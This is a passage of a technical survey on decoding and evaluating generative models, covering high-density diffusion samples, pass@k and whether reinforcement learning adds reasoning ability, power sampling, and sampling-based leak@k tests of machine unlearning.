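The high-density sampler adds no fresh noise but keeps the full weight on the score. Removing the noise is not enough to raise the density, because diffusion models can also produce ordinary samples without fresh noise by halving the weight on the score.

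This procedure is an approximation because real images don't follow a normal distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions). If they did, it would end almost exactly at the densest image that could lie behind the partly noisy one. Karczewski and colleagues also derived an exact method, but for images of 256 by 256 pixels each step would take roughly 400,000 times as much computation as one evaluation of the score. The exact method also assumes that the densest point moves smoothly as the noise falls, which isn't always true. Their images are therefore not proven modes, although they are far denser than ordinary samples.

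They first tested the sampler on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. At several noise levels, they compared the high-density image with 512 ordinary samples that started from the same noisy image, and none of the samples had a higher density. They then compared average densities for several models. The table gives the negative logarithm of the density, in bits per number in the image, so lower values mean higher density.

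| Training images | Ordinary samples | Densest setting of the high-density sampler |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.23 | 0.46 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels | 3.16 | −2.74 |
| Faces, 256 × 256 pixels | 1.01 | −4.01 |
| Churches, 256 × 256 pixels | 0.77 | −1.15 |

(Negative values are possible because a density, unlike a probability, can exceed one.)

A color image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers, so a gap of 5.02 bits per number means the model assigns the high-density faces about 2⁹⁸⁷⁰⁰⁰ times the density it assigns ordinary samples. These faces still never appear in sampling because they occupy almost no volume.

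### Blank images, cartoons and blur

The high-density images have much less detail than ordinary samples, and their appearance depends on the threshold, which is the noise level at which the sampler switches to high density. A high threshold gives a blank image, a moderate one gives something like a cartoon, and a low one gives a blurry picture. At high noise almost any picture could still emerge, while at low noise only the fine detail is undecided.

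The training photographs included no cartoons, which Karczewski and colleagues found surprising. That alone doesn't prove the models learned badly, since any realistic record of the biased coin's flips would also lack the all-heads sequence.

They also blurred real photographs of faces that the model hadn't trained on. Blurring always raised the density, and stronger blurring raised it more. Density also had a 97% correlation with how little information an image contained, measured by its compressed file size. This figure probably overstates the relationship among ordinary photographs, because the 1,344 images in the test included six levels of blur, which affects both density and file size.

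Simple images probably have higher density because they can vary in fewer ways. Hair can fall in many slightly different patterns, and the model has to spread its probability over all of them. A smooth patch has far fewer variations, so its probability is concentrated in a smaller volume and its density is higher. Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, behaved the same way. Its high-density images were blurry or cartoon-like even when prompts asked for a photo.

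Earlier researchers thought some diffusion models succeeded because they avoided images of very low density. Karczewski and colleagues conclude that a good sampler should avoid very high densities too. Readers' ratings of GPT-2's text showed the same pattern, rising with the text's probability and then falling.

### A mode that depends on the scale

The mode of continuous data has a further problem, which is that it moves when the scale of measurement changes. Let Z be a standard normal variable, the bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Its density is

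φ(z) = e^(−z²/2) / √(2π)

which is highest at z = 0. Now record the same outcomes as Y = e^Z. Since e⁰ = 1, one might expect the mode of Y to be 1.

The change-of-variables formula, which *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (2023) uses to explain this problem, divides the old density by the amount of stretching at each point. The slope of e^z is e^z, which equals y, so the density of Y is

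p(y) = φ(ln y) / y

Its logarithm is −(ln y)²/2 − ln y plus a constant. Writing u for ln y gives −u²/2 − u, whose slope is −u − 1. The slope is zero at u = −1, so the mode of Y is e⁻¹, or about 0.37. Two narrow ranges of Z show what happened:

| | Around Z = 0 | Around Z = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Range of Z | −0.05 to 0.05 | −1.05 to −0.95 |
| Probability | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Same range in Y | 0.951 to 1.051 | 0.350 to 0.387 |
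| Width in Y | 0.100 | 0.037 |
| Probability divided by width in Y | 0.40 | 0.66 |

The probabilities are the same on both scales, but the exponential narrows the second range to about a third of its original width, which raises its density above that of the first. Replacing each value of Z with its percentile removes the mode, because every value from 0 to 100 then has the same density.

The same applies to images, whose brightness can be recorded on different scales. Switching to the logarithm of brightness multiplies an image's density by the product of its brightness values, so an image twice as bright throughout as another gains one bit per value relative to it. That could easily reorder images of similar density. Closing the five-bit gap for faces would take a 32-fold difference in brightness, so this particular change probably wouldn't make ordinary faces the densest.

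*Parametrization invariant interpretation of priors and posteriors* (2021) and *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) keep the mode fixed when the scale changes by adjusting the measure of volume to match. But the mode still depends on which measure of volume is chosen at the start. The mode of Y is 1 if equal ratios count as equal distances, and 0.37 if equal differences do.

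*Measuring Statistical Evidence* (2024) suggests dividing the values into meaningful steps, which gives each step an ordinary probability. The most probable step still depends on how the steps are chosen. With steps of 0.1 in Y, it is 0.3 to 0.4. Text and protein sequences don't have this problem because they consist of separate symbols, and renaming the symbols doesn't change any probabilities.

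Sampling works on any scale. Raising e to the power of each draw of Z gives correct draws of Y, and half of them fall below 1, just as half the draws of Z fall below 0. A tester still has to decide whether to average Y or Z, because the average of Y is about 1.65, while e raised to the average of Z is 1.

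## Mathematical reasoning in base language models

Favoring probable outputs often improves a model's answers in mathematics, although it made translations too short, stories repetitive and images blank. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba, solves about half of a standard set of competition problems when it samples freely, and about three quarters when sampling favors its more probable solutions.

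A math problem usually has one correct final answer, so a computer can check hundreds of attempts. Researchers can then measure how often a model solves a problem at least once in many tries, which a single answer can't show.

### Success in at least one of k attempts

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled outputs is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used it to test Codex, an OpenAI model for writing programs. The paper's benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 programming problems with an average of 7.7 automatic tests each. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100, where a problem counts as solved if at least one program passes its tests.

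If each sample is correct with probability p, all k samples fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For one HumanEval problem p was only 0.005, yet pass@100 was about 39%.

Nobody knows p exactly, so pass@k has to be estimated. Drawing k samples and checking whether any is correct gives an unbiased estimate, but a noisy one, since the result for each problem is either 0 or 1. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number of samples, n, and count the correct ones, c. They then work out what share of all possible groups of k samples contains a correct one. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k samples out of n. A group fails only if all its members come from the n − c incorrect samples, and there are C(n − c, k) such groups. The estimate is therefore

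1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

With 10 samples, 2 of them correct, and k = 5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 possible groups of five, of which C(8, 5) = 56 contain no correct sample. The estimate is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78.

This estimate is unbiased because each group of k samples consists of k independent draws, which all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The expected share of failing groups is the average of these probabilities, so it is also (1 − p)^k.

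Putting the observed success rate, c/n, into the first formula instead gives an estimate that is too low on average. In the example, it gives 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67. The estimate is low because this method is equivalent to drawing from the ten samples with replacement, and drawing the same failed sample twice adds no new attempt. Chen and colleagues found that some of this bias remained even when n was more than five times k.

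Pass@k still depends on how the samples are drawn. For one Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since varied attempts help only when there are many of them. Pass@k also assumes that something can recognize a correct answer, like the oracle in the translation experiments. (A related measure, leak@k, applies to models trained to forget facts.)

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

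A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to make it better at mathematics. The model generates several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the solutions with correct answers more probable. In 2025 researchers began to dispute whether this teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

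Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, varying the number of attempts per problem (k). They used models of 7 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5 and LLaMA families, six sets of math problems, and up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but their gains from more attempts leveled off, and the base models usually overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128.

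The curves can cross even with only two problems. Suppose a base model solves each of them 5% of the time, while the trained model solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. Pass@1 is then 5% for the base model and 45% for the trained one. But the trained model's pass@k can never exceed 50%, and the base model's is higher once each model gets at least 14 attempts per problem.

In a separate experiment, Yue and colleagues tested one 7-billion-parameter model at several stages of training:

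| Training steps | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Single-attempt accuracy improved greatly, while pass@256 fell with longer training. The differences at k = 256 are small, and they don't all favor the base model. Yue and colleagues also compared six training algorithms. At k = 256, all six trained models slightly outperformed the base model on MATH500, and three did so on Omni-MATH. These results are less one-sided than their statement that base models consistently perform better.

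Their other evidence is that the trained models solved few problems that the base models could not. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American high school competition, a base model solved 23 at least once, including all 19 that its trained version solved. In a group of programming problems, the base model solved all but one of the 20 that the trained model solved. Training on solutions written by a stronger model instead raised pass@k at every k.

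### Lucky guesses

At large k, a model can score by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Guessing may also favor the base model, whose answers vary more.

To test this objection, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to problems that a model had solved in less than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the base model had at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME, they first removed problems that a model could sometimes answer without reasoning, which left 18. The base model had valid reasoning for 5 of 6 hard problems, excluding one unclear case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. The curves also crossed for programming, where guessing is nearly useless.

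These checks make it unlikely that guessing explains the whole result, but the AIME check covers very few problems and the standard may have been lenient. One of the two AIME solutions that Yue and colleagues print as examples of correct reasoning reaches the right answer, 73, through two mistakes that cancel out. It gives the sum of 195, 367, 562 and 900 as 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later uses 805 where the sum is 905. Its final method is sound, but a careful grader would not call the solution correct.

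### Replies through 2026

Several papers reach the opposite conclusion, including *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) and *ProRL* (2025), which argues that longer training expands what a model can solve. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model would eventually surpass its base model with more training.

In October 2026, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) published a more detailed reply, *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and tested the base and trained models on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. They also built a hybrid that sampled from the base model unless the two models' most probable next tokens differed. At those positions, about 4% of the total, it used the trained model's choice.

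| | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Hybrid | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

The first two rows support Yue and colleagues, since the trained model's large lead is gone by k = 256. The hybrid kept nearly all of the improvement in single attempts and did better than the trained model at k = 256. Its lead over the base model there could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from −0.3 to 10.7 points. The hybrid also ran both models at every step, so an equal number of attempts took more computation.

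Some of what training adds is simple. The trained model nearly always starts its solutions with "Alright", and forcing the base model to start with that word raised its pass@1 from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from training. The trained model also often writes "Wait" when it checks its work, but forcing the base model to write that word at fixed points cut its pass@1 by more than half.

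Zhang and colleagues say that their results don't show reinforcement learning creating solutions that the base model could never produce. No experiment of this kind could show that, because a language model gives every text a nonzero probability. The dispute can only be about which solutions appear within a realistic number of attempts. For models of this size and a few hundred steps of training, the evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing solutions more likely, which is still valuable to a user who gets one answer and can't check 256 samples.

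### Sharpening the distribution without training

If training mainly makes probable solutions more probable, it might be possible to do the same without training. Karan and Du tried this by raising the probability of every whole output to a power α and rescaling:

π(y | x) = p(y | x)^α / Σ p(y′ | x)^α

The sum runs over all possible outputs y′. At α = 1, this is the model's own distribution. As α grows, it concentrates on the most probable output. Karan and Du mostly used α = 4, so an output that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

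Temperature acts on one token at a time, so lowering it to 1/4 is not equivalent. A simplified problem, adapted from *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026), shows why this matters. A model starts its solution with either PLAN or GUESS. PLAN has a probability of 0.4 and only one continuation. GUESS has a probability of 0.6, spread evenly over ten answers, so each complete guess has a probability of 0.06.

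The mode is PLAN, at 0.4. Greedy decoding misses it, because GUESS is the more probable first token. At a temperature of 1/4, the model picks GUESS with probability

0.6⁴ / (0.6⁴ + 0.4⁴) = 0.1296 / 0.1552 ≈ 0.84

With α = 4, power sampling picks PLAN with probability

0.4⁴ / (0.4⁴ + 10 × 0.06⁴) = 0.0256 / 0.02573 ≈ 0.995

| Method | PLAN | GUESS |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestral sampling | 40% | 60% |
| Greedy decoding | 0% | 100% |
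| Temperature 1/4 | 16% | 84% |
| Power sampling, α = 4 | 99.5% | 0.5% |

Power sampling gives GUESS less weight because its probability is split among ten answers. The effect depends on how many answers there are. In the original version by Ji and colleagues, GUESS leads to only two, and power sampling picks PLAN about 55% of the time. The arithmetic doesn't make PLAN correct, so power sampling helps only if correct solutions tend to be more probable than individual wrong ones.

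### How power sampling works

The sum over all outputs is impossible to compute. Karan and Du avoid it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution when only the ratios between probabilities are known. Their version builds a solution in blocks of 192 tokens:

1. Sample the next block from the base model at a temperature of 1/4.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far. Keep everything before it and sample the rest again, which turns the current text y into a candidate y′.
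3. Compute the acceptance probability A = min(1, [p(y′ | x) / p(y | x)]^α × q(y | y′) / q(y′ | y)), where q(y′ | y) is the probability of proposing y′ when the current text is y.
4. Replace y with y′ with probability A. Otherwise keep y.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 ten times, then add another block, until the solution is complete.

The first ratio in step 3 favors texts that are more probable under the model. The second corrects for step 2 proposing some texts more often than others. The sum that is impossible to compute would appear on both the top and bottom of the first ratio, so it cancels.

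In the PLAN and GUESS example, suppose every proposal is a fresh sample from the base model. If the current text is a guess and the candidate is PLAN, the two ratios multiply to (0.4/0.06)⁴ × (0.06/0.4), or about 296, so the algorithm always accepts. If the current text is PLAN and the candidate is a guess, the product is (0.06/0.4)³, so the algorithm accepts about 0.3% of the time. It therefore leaves GUESS in 40% of steps, because that is how often it proposes PLAN, but leaves PLAN in only 0.2%. Over a long run it spends 99.5% of its time on PLAN, which matches the target distribution.

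With a real model, nobody knows how many steps the algorithm needs to reach the right distribution. Karan and Du calculate that even with ten steps per block, an average solution of 679 tokens requires generating 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. One faster version, described in *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026), generates several solutions in parallel, regularly dropping those that fit the target distribution poorly and copying those that fit it well. On one model, this took 1.6 times as long as ordinary sampling, compared with 28 times for the original method, and accuracy was similar.

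### Results on standard benchmarks

Karan and Du compared power sampling with a model trained by reinforcement learning on math problems. These are their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Temperature 1/4 | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
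| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling came close to reinforcement learning on mathematics and beat it on programming, which the training had not covered. Its answers also stayed varied. On MATH500, its pass@k was higher than the trained model's for every k above 1 and matched the base model's at large k.

But lowering the temperature accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points gained on MATH500. Some of the programming gains also look inflated. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, Karan and Du report the same ordinary-sampling scores on HumanEval and GPQA as for the math model, which suggests a copying error. They give its HumanEval score as 32.9%, but Azizi and colleagues measured 64.0% and found that power sampling added 12 points rather than 29. Power sampling's largest reported lead over reinforcement learning, 59.8 points on HumanEval with a small Microsoft model,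 arose partly because training had lowered the model's score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

Ji and colleagues added a simpler method to the comparison, which draws 16 solutions and returns the most common final answer. On MATH500, this majority vote beat the original power sampler for two of three models, with 78.9% against 74.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A vote adds up the probability of all the solutions that reach the same answer, whereas power sampling favors individual solutions with high probability. An answer with many different derivations therefore does better under the vote.

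### A harder test

Zhang and colleagues also tried power sampling on Qwen3-4B-Base, using the original α and number of steps per block. They capped solutions at 8,192 tokens and compared power sampling with greedy decoding and with sampling at a temperature of 0.6.

| Problems | Greedy | Sampling | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 71.80% | 71.10% | 73.45% |
| AIME 2025 | 13.33% | 9.58% | 13.75% |
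| AIME 2022–2024 | 11.11% | 10.00% | 10.00% |

Power sampling improved results slightly on MATH500 but not consistently on AIME. On AIME 2025, it produced 33 correct solutions out of 240, compared with 23 for ordinary sampling, but greedy decoding did equally well with a fraction of the compute. Such differences are also within the usual variation, since another run of ordinary sampling on the 2024 problems scored 12.5% instead of 10.0%. With a model twice the size, power sampling did slightly worse than both alternatives on the 2024 and 2025 problems. The models trained by reinforcement learning scored much higher throughout.

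On AIME, power sampling also raised the share of solutions that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%.

The sampler may be part of the problem. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu, 2026) notes that a solution often depends on an early choice, such as which method of proof to use. If that choice comes 50 tokens into a text of 3,000, a random position has less than a 2% chance of being early enough to change it. The other proposals only rewrite details. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu instead resample from points where the model suddenly becomes less sure of the next token, and they report consistent gains, including on the 2026 AIME. So the October result counts against power sampling as Karan and Du ran it, but it doesn't rule out a better version.

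### Why high probability helps here and hurts in translation

One reason is that a solution with one wrong digit usually gets no credit, whereas a translation with one odd word is still mostly right. Random sampling regularly introduces such small mistakes over several hundred tokens. Favoring probable tokens removes many of them, much as the mode of the misspelled stories had no misspellings. This fits the finding that lowering the temperature alone brings most of the gain.

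Wrong solutions also tend to differ from one another. There are many ways to make an arithmetic mistake, so each wrong result gets only a little probability, like each of the ten guesses. In translation, the probability is instead split among the good outputs, and the empty output corresponds to PLAN. The advantage for correct solutions should shrink on hard problems, where the model may have no reliable method and a common mistake can be more probable than any correct solution.

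But the contrast is smaller than it looks, because the most probable translations were good once their length was fixed. Length also matters for Codex's programs. Choosing the sample with the highest average log-probability per token beat choosing one at random, but choosing by total log-probability, which penalizes length, could be slightly worse than random.

Power sampling also uses total probability, yet its solutions on MATH500 averaged 679 tokens, against 600 for ordinary samples. It probably avoids the bias towards short outputs because it never finds the shortest ones. LLaMA-7B typically gave an empty response a probability of 1 in 8,800. If a math model did the same, a 679-token solution would need an average token probability (a geometric mean) of 98.7% to be more probable than an empty one. If every solution also had a probability below one in a million, exact power sampling with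 α = 4 would return the empty answer more than 99% of the time. The actual sampler would almost never propose it, because a temperature of 1/4 makes an improbable end token far rarer. Nobody has measured how probable empty answers are for these models, but power sampling may depend on search errors, as beam search does in translation.

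## Models trained to forget facts

Unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen facts or texts from a model without harming its other abilities. Developers might use it when someone asks them to delete personal data, or when a publisher objects to their use of its books. One correct answer in 256 attempts, which is a good sign on a math problem, may be a bad sign when the model was trained to forget that answer.

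The most reliable way to remove a text from a model is to retrain the model without it. That costs too much for large models, so researchers look for cheaper methods and compare the results with a retrained model. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for unlearning, states that an unlearned model should behave as if it had never been trained on the text.

### Why greedy decoding can miss a memory

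Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built the *TOFU* benchmark from facts that no model could have learned beforehand. They used GPT-4 to generate 200 fictional authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers train a model on all 200 authors, then try to make it forget some of them, usually 20.

TOFU tests forgetting by asking a model about the forgotten authors, decoding greedily, and comparing the answers with the originals using ROUGE, a score based on the words that two texts share. But Maini and colleagues warned of an "illusion of forgetting", in which greedy decoding gives a wrong answer although the right one is as probable as before. They therefore also compared the probabilities of right and wrong answers with those from a model that had never trained on the forgotten authors. Later papers often describe unlearning research as relying almost entirely on greedy decoding,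 which is fair as a description of the usual practice but overlooks TOFU's comparison of probabilities.

In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) give an example of how greedy decoding can miss a memorized text. They gave a Pythia model the first 50 tokens of a training passage and checked whether it produced the next 50. Greedy decoding got the first 36 right. The correct 37th token was only the second most probable, so greedy decoding chose another and never returned to the passage. Had it chosen the correct token, it would have reproduced the rest. Top-k sampling with k = 40 had a 16.2% chance of producing all 50 tokens.

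### Bounds on the chance of a leak

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, propose testing unlearning with many samples per question. They check each sample for a leak and calculate an upper bound on the model's leak probability. If none of n samples leaks, the bound at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), because a model with that leak probability would produce n clean samples only 5% of the time. With 1,024 samples, the bound is about 0.29% if none leaks, and it rises with the number of leaks.

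They tried this on a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Greedy decoding suggested that the model had forgotten, but with sampling, the upper bound was above 10% for 38% of the questions. (The true leak probabilities may be lower, since these are upper bounds.)

On TOFU, the average ROUGE score of the samples matched the greedy score for two of the unlearning methods, but the greedy score did not show how much the samples varied.

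ROUGE also detects leaks poorly. In one TOFU example, the correct answer is that an author writes historical fiction. An output that replaces the genre with "fantasy" but otherwise repeats the sentence still scores 0.8 out of 1. Maini and colleagues found that two models scored 0.36 and 0.44 before they were trained on any data about the invented authors.

### The highest leak score among k samples

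Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, address someone who asks the same question repeatedly and needs only one good answer. Each sample gets a leak score S between 0 and 1, and the metric is the expected highest score among k independent samples:

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)]

If every score is either 0 or 1, this is pass@k with leaks in place of correct solutions.

Like the estimate for pass@k, this one uses n samples and averages the highest score over all groups of k. Suppose three samples score 0, 0.2 and 0.9, and k is 2. The three pairs have highest scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, so the estimate is 2.0/3, or about 0.67, compared with an average of about 0.37 for a single sample.

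With 200 samples there are too many groups to list, but a formula gives the same result. Sort the scores from lowest to highest as s₁ to s_n, and let s₀ = 0. Then

estimated leak@k = Σ (s_j − s_(j−1)) × [1 − C(j − 1, k) / C(n, k)]

where j runs from 1 to n and C(n, k) is again the number of possible groups. The bracket is the share of groups that contain at least one of the samples from s_j upwards. In the example, the formula gives 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × (1 − 1/3), which is again 0.67.

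With 200 samples per question, the estimates were stable. Over 25 repetitions with one model, the standard deviation on TOFU was 0.0066 at k = 128 and smaller at lower k.

### Leaks on TOFU and MUSE

For TOFU, Reisizadeh and colleagues tested a Llama model with about a billion parameters on the 400 questions about 20 authors it had been trained to forget. A separate language model scored each output 1 if it implied the correct answer and 0 if it didn't. The table shows their results for ancestral sampling.

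GradDiff trains the model away from the answers it should forget while continuing to train it on the others. NPO lowers the probability of those answers relative to the original model, and BLUR-NPO is a variant of it. NPO+ENT, the remedy Scholten and colleagues proposed, also makes the outputs less varied. PMC trains the model on its own preferred responses. RULE is Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method. The last column is the average score on facts the model should still know.

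| Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 64 | k = 128 | Facts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.844 | 0.886 | 0.369 |
| Retrained without the 20 authors | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.565 | 0.622 | 0.382 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.786 | 0.835 | 0.364 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.692 | 0.745 | 0.369 |
| NPO+ENT | 0.246 | 0.514 | 0.712 | 0.764 | 0.377 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.496 | 0.552 | 0.350 |
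| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.480 | 0.602 | 0.377 |
| PMC | 0.010 | 0.047 | 0.123 | 0.149 | 0.235 |
| RULE with GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.029 | 0.041 | 0.397 |

Every model leaks more often when more samples are drawn, and the number of samples can change the ranking. LoUK, another unlearning method, leaks less than half as often as BLUR-NPO with one sample but more often than BLUR-NPO with 128. NPO+ENT, which makes outputs less varied, leaks slightly more than plain NPO at every number of samples, so reducing variety did not help here.

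Measured leakage also depends heavily on the sampling settings. With a nucleus threshold of 0.2, leaks on TOFU hardly increased with k, even at a temperature of 1. Such a low threshold usually leaves only one or a few tokens to choose from, so sampling is close to greedy decoding.

The MUSE test used 100 questions about BBC news stories, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, and ROUGE as the leak score. As k increased from 1 to 128, leak@k rose from 0.38 to 0.97 before unlearning, from 0.23 to 0.94 after unlearning with NPO, and from 0.12 to 0.79 after unlearning with BLUR-NPO.

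Some of the values in between must be wrong. For a method called SimNPO, leak@k rises from 0.44 at k = 2 to 0.50 at k = 4, then to 0.74 at k = 8. Each extra sample can raise this expected maximum by no more than the previous one did, so doubling k can add at most twice as much as the doubling before it. After a rise of 0.06, the next rise could be at most about 0.12, but the reported one is 0.24. The general increase is still plausible because the TOFU results also show it, without this inconsistency.

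### Right answers from a model that never saw the text

Reisizadeh and colleagues open with a MUSE question about what number will replace 666 on the bus route to Hel in Poland. The answer is 669. None of three unlearned models gave it under greedy decoding, but all three gave it at least once among 64 samples.

But the model retrained without the news story also gave 669 among its 64 samples, so it can't have learned the number from that story. The answer may have been chance, since changing the last digit of 666 leaves only nine options, or it may have come from another article about the route in the training data. The retrained model's samples also included the correct answers to questions about how many jobs Vodafone would cut and how much data some hackers had stolen. A correct sample is therefore not enough to show that a model retained a fact. Testers also need to know how often a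 model that was never trained on the fact gives the same answer.

On TOFU, the retrained model's leak@128 is 0.622, although it had never read about these 20 authors, who are invented. NPO's score of 0.745 is only 0.123 higher, and BLUR-NPO and LoUK score below the retrained model. Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to make models truly forget. Their TOFU results support this for GradDiff and NPO, but not for BLUR-NPO or LoUK. They define success as a low leak@1 that grows slowly with k, and by that definition BLUR-NPO and LoUK do better than retraining, which is supposed to be the ideal.

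Comparing greedy decoding with the average sample also gives an unexpected result:

| Share of TOFU answers that leak | Greedy decoding | Average sample |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 34.3% | 30.8% |
| Retrained | 8.3% | 16.8% |
| NPO | 19.0% | 20.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 9.5% | 11.1% |

Greedy decoding makes NPO look worse than retraining by 10.7 percentage points. Sampling reduces the gap to 3.7 points because the retrained model is right twice as often when sampled as it is under greedy decoding. Sampling can therefore make an unlearning method look better when the method is compared with a baseline.

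NPO's average leak rate is similar under greedy decoding and sampling because large differences on individual questions nearly cancel out. Samples leaked 10.7% of the time on questions where greedy decoding did not leak, and only 62.4% of the time on questions where it did.

The retrained model probably gets many answers right by guessing, because an author's genre, for example, has few plausible values. Errors by the scoring model may add to the total. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 200, about 47% of questions would have at least one false leak among 128 samples. Comparing with the retrained model should remove much of this effect if the scoring model makes similar mistakes on both models.

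One retrained model is still an imperfect baseline. The statistical tests in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) could distinguish a retrained model from others that had also never seen the data but were trained with a different batch size or for half as many steps. The paper proposes checking instead whether the unlearned model is closer to the retrained model than to the original. By leak@128 alone, GradDiff is closer to the original and NPO is about halfway between the two. Retraining may also change very little. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports a case with little separation between the original and retrained models, which would make even a perfect deletion hard to detect.

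### What a very low leak score means

Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, RULE, trains the model not to leak. It samples 20 answers to each question about the facts to be forgotten, adds the answers that leak to the material the model must forget, trains again, and repeats the cycle three times. RULE's leak@128 on TOFU was 0.041, and it also had the best score on the facts to keep. Leak@128 can therefore be low for a model that still works.

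This test favored RULE, because the scoring model that judged the results had also picked the leaks for training, and the test reused the training questions. On MUSE, where the training and test questions did not overlap, RULE's leak@128 was 0.68, compared with 0.79 for BLUR-NPO. With one sample, RULE did slightly worse, at 0.15 compared with 0.12.

A score far below the retrained model's may also be a fault. If a question has two plausible answers, a model that was never trained on the fact should give each of them some of the time. If a model never gives the right answer, someone can identify that answer by its absence. Lee and colleagues describe a related problem, over-unlearning, in which the model gives a text such a low probability that an outsider can tell it was in the training data.

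A model can also avoid leaks because it no longer works. In Lee and colleagues' tests, two unlearning methods scored 0 out of 100 on the forgotten news, but they also scored 0 on the news they were supposed to keep. The retrained model scored 33.1 on the forgotten news and 55.0 on the news to be kept.

A model may still hold information that its samples never leak. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained small decoders to read answers from a model's internal activity. For one news question, a model trained to forget the answer gave 2004, while a decoder attached to an earlier layer gave the correct year, 2005. Earlier layers can carry information that the final layer doesn't use, and no number of output samples would then reveal it. These decoders need a baseline too, because they are trained on some of the forgotten answers and might guess others.

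Sampling is now an established way to check unlearning. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), a benchmark paper, lists sampling among its methods for recovering forgotten knowledge and credits Scholten and colleagues.

### Rare correct answers as a sign of what a model will learn

A rare correct sample is better evidence of knowledge when the answer is hard to guess. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the codes for 800 medical terms in a standard catalog, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. Before further training, they drew 50 samples per term and called a fact latent if at least one sample was right. They then trained the model on all 800 facts for 20 epochs (passes through the data) and tested it with greedy decoding after each epoch.

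| | Latent facts | Other facts |
|---|---|---|
| Learned by epoch 20 | 98.4% | 69.7% |
| Average time to learn | 2.9 epochs | 11.4 epochs |

The model took an average of 1.0 epoch to learn the latent facts it got right in at least 10% of samples, and 3.4 epochs to learn the other latent facts. After adjusting for how often the terms and codes appear in medical sources, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi still found that the model learned latent facts at about 2.7 times the rate of other facts. (They report 2.6 in the text and 2.72 in the table.) This ratio is an average over the 20 epochs, because the advantage changed during training.

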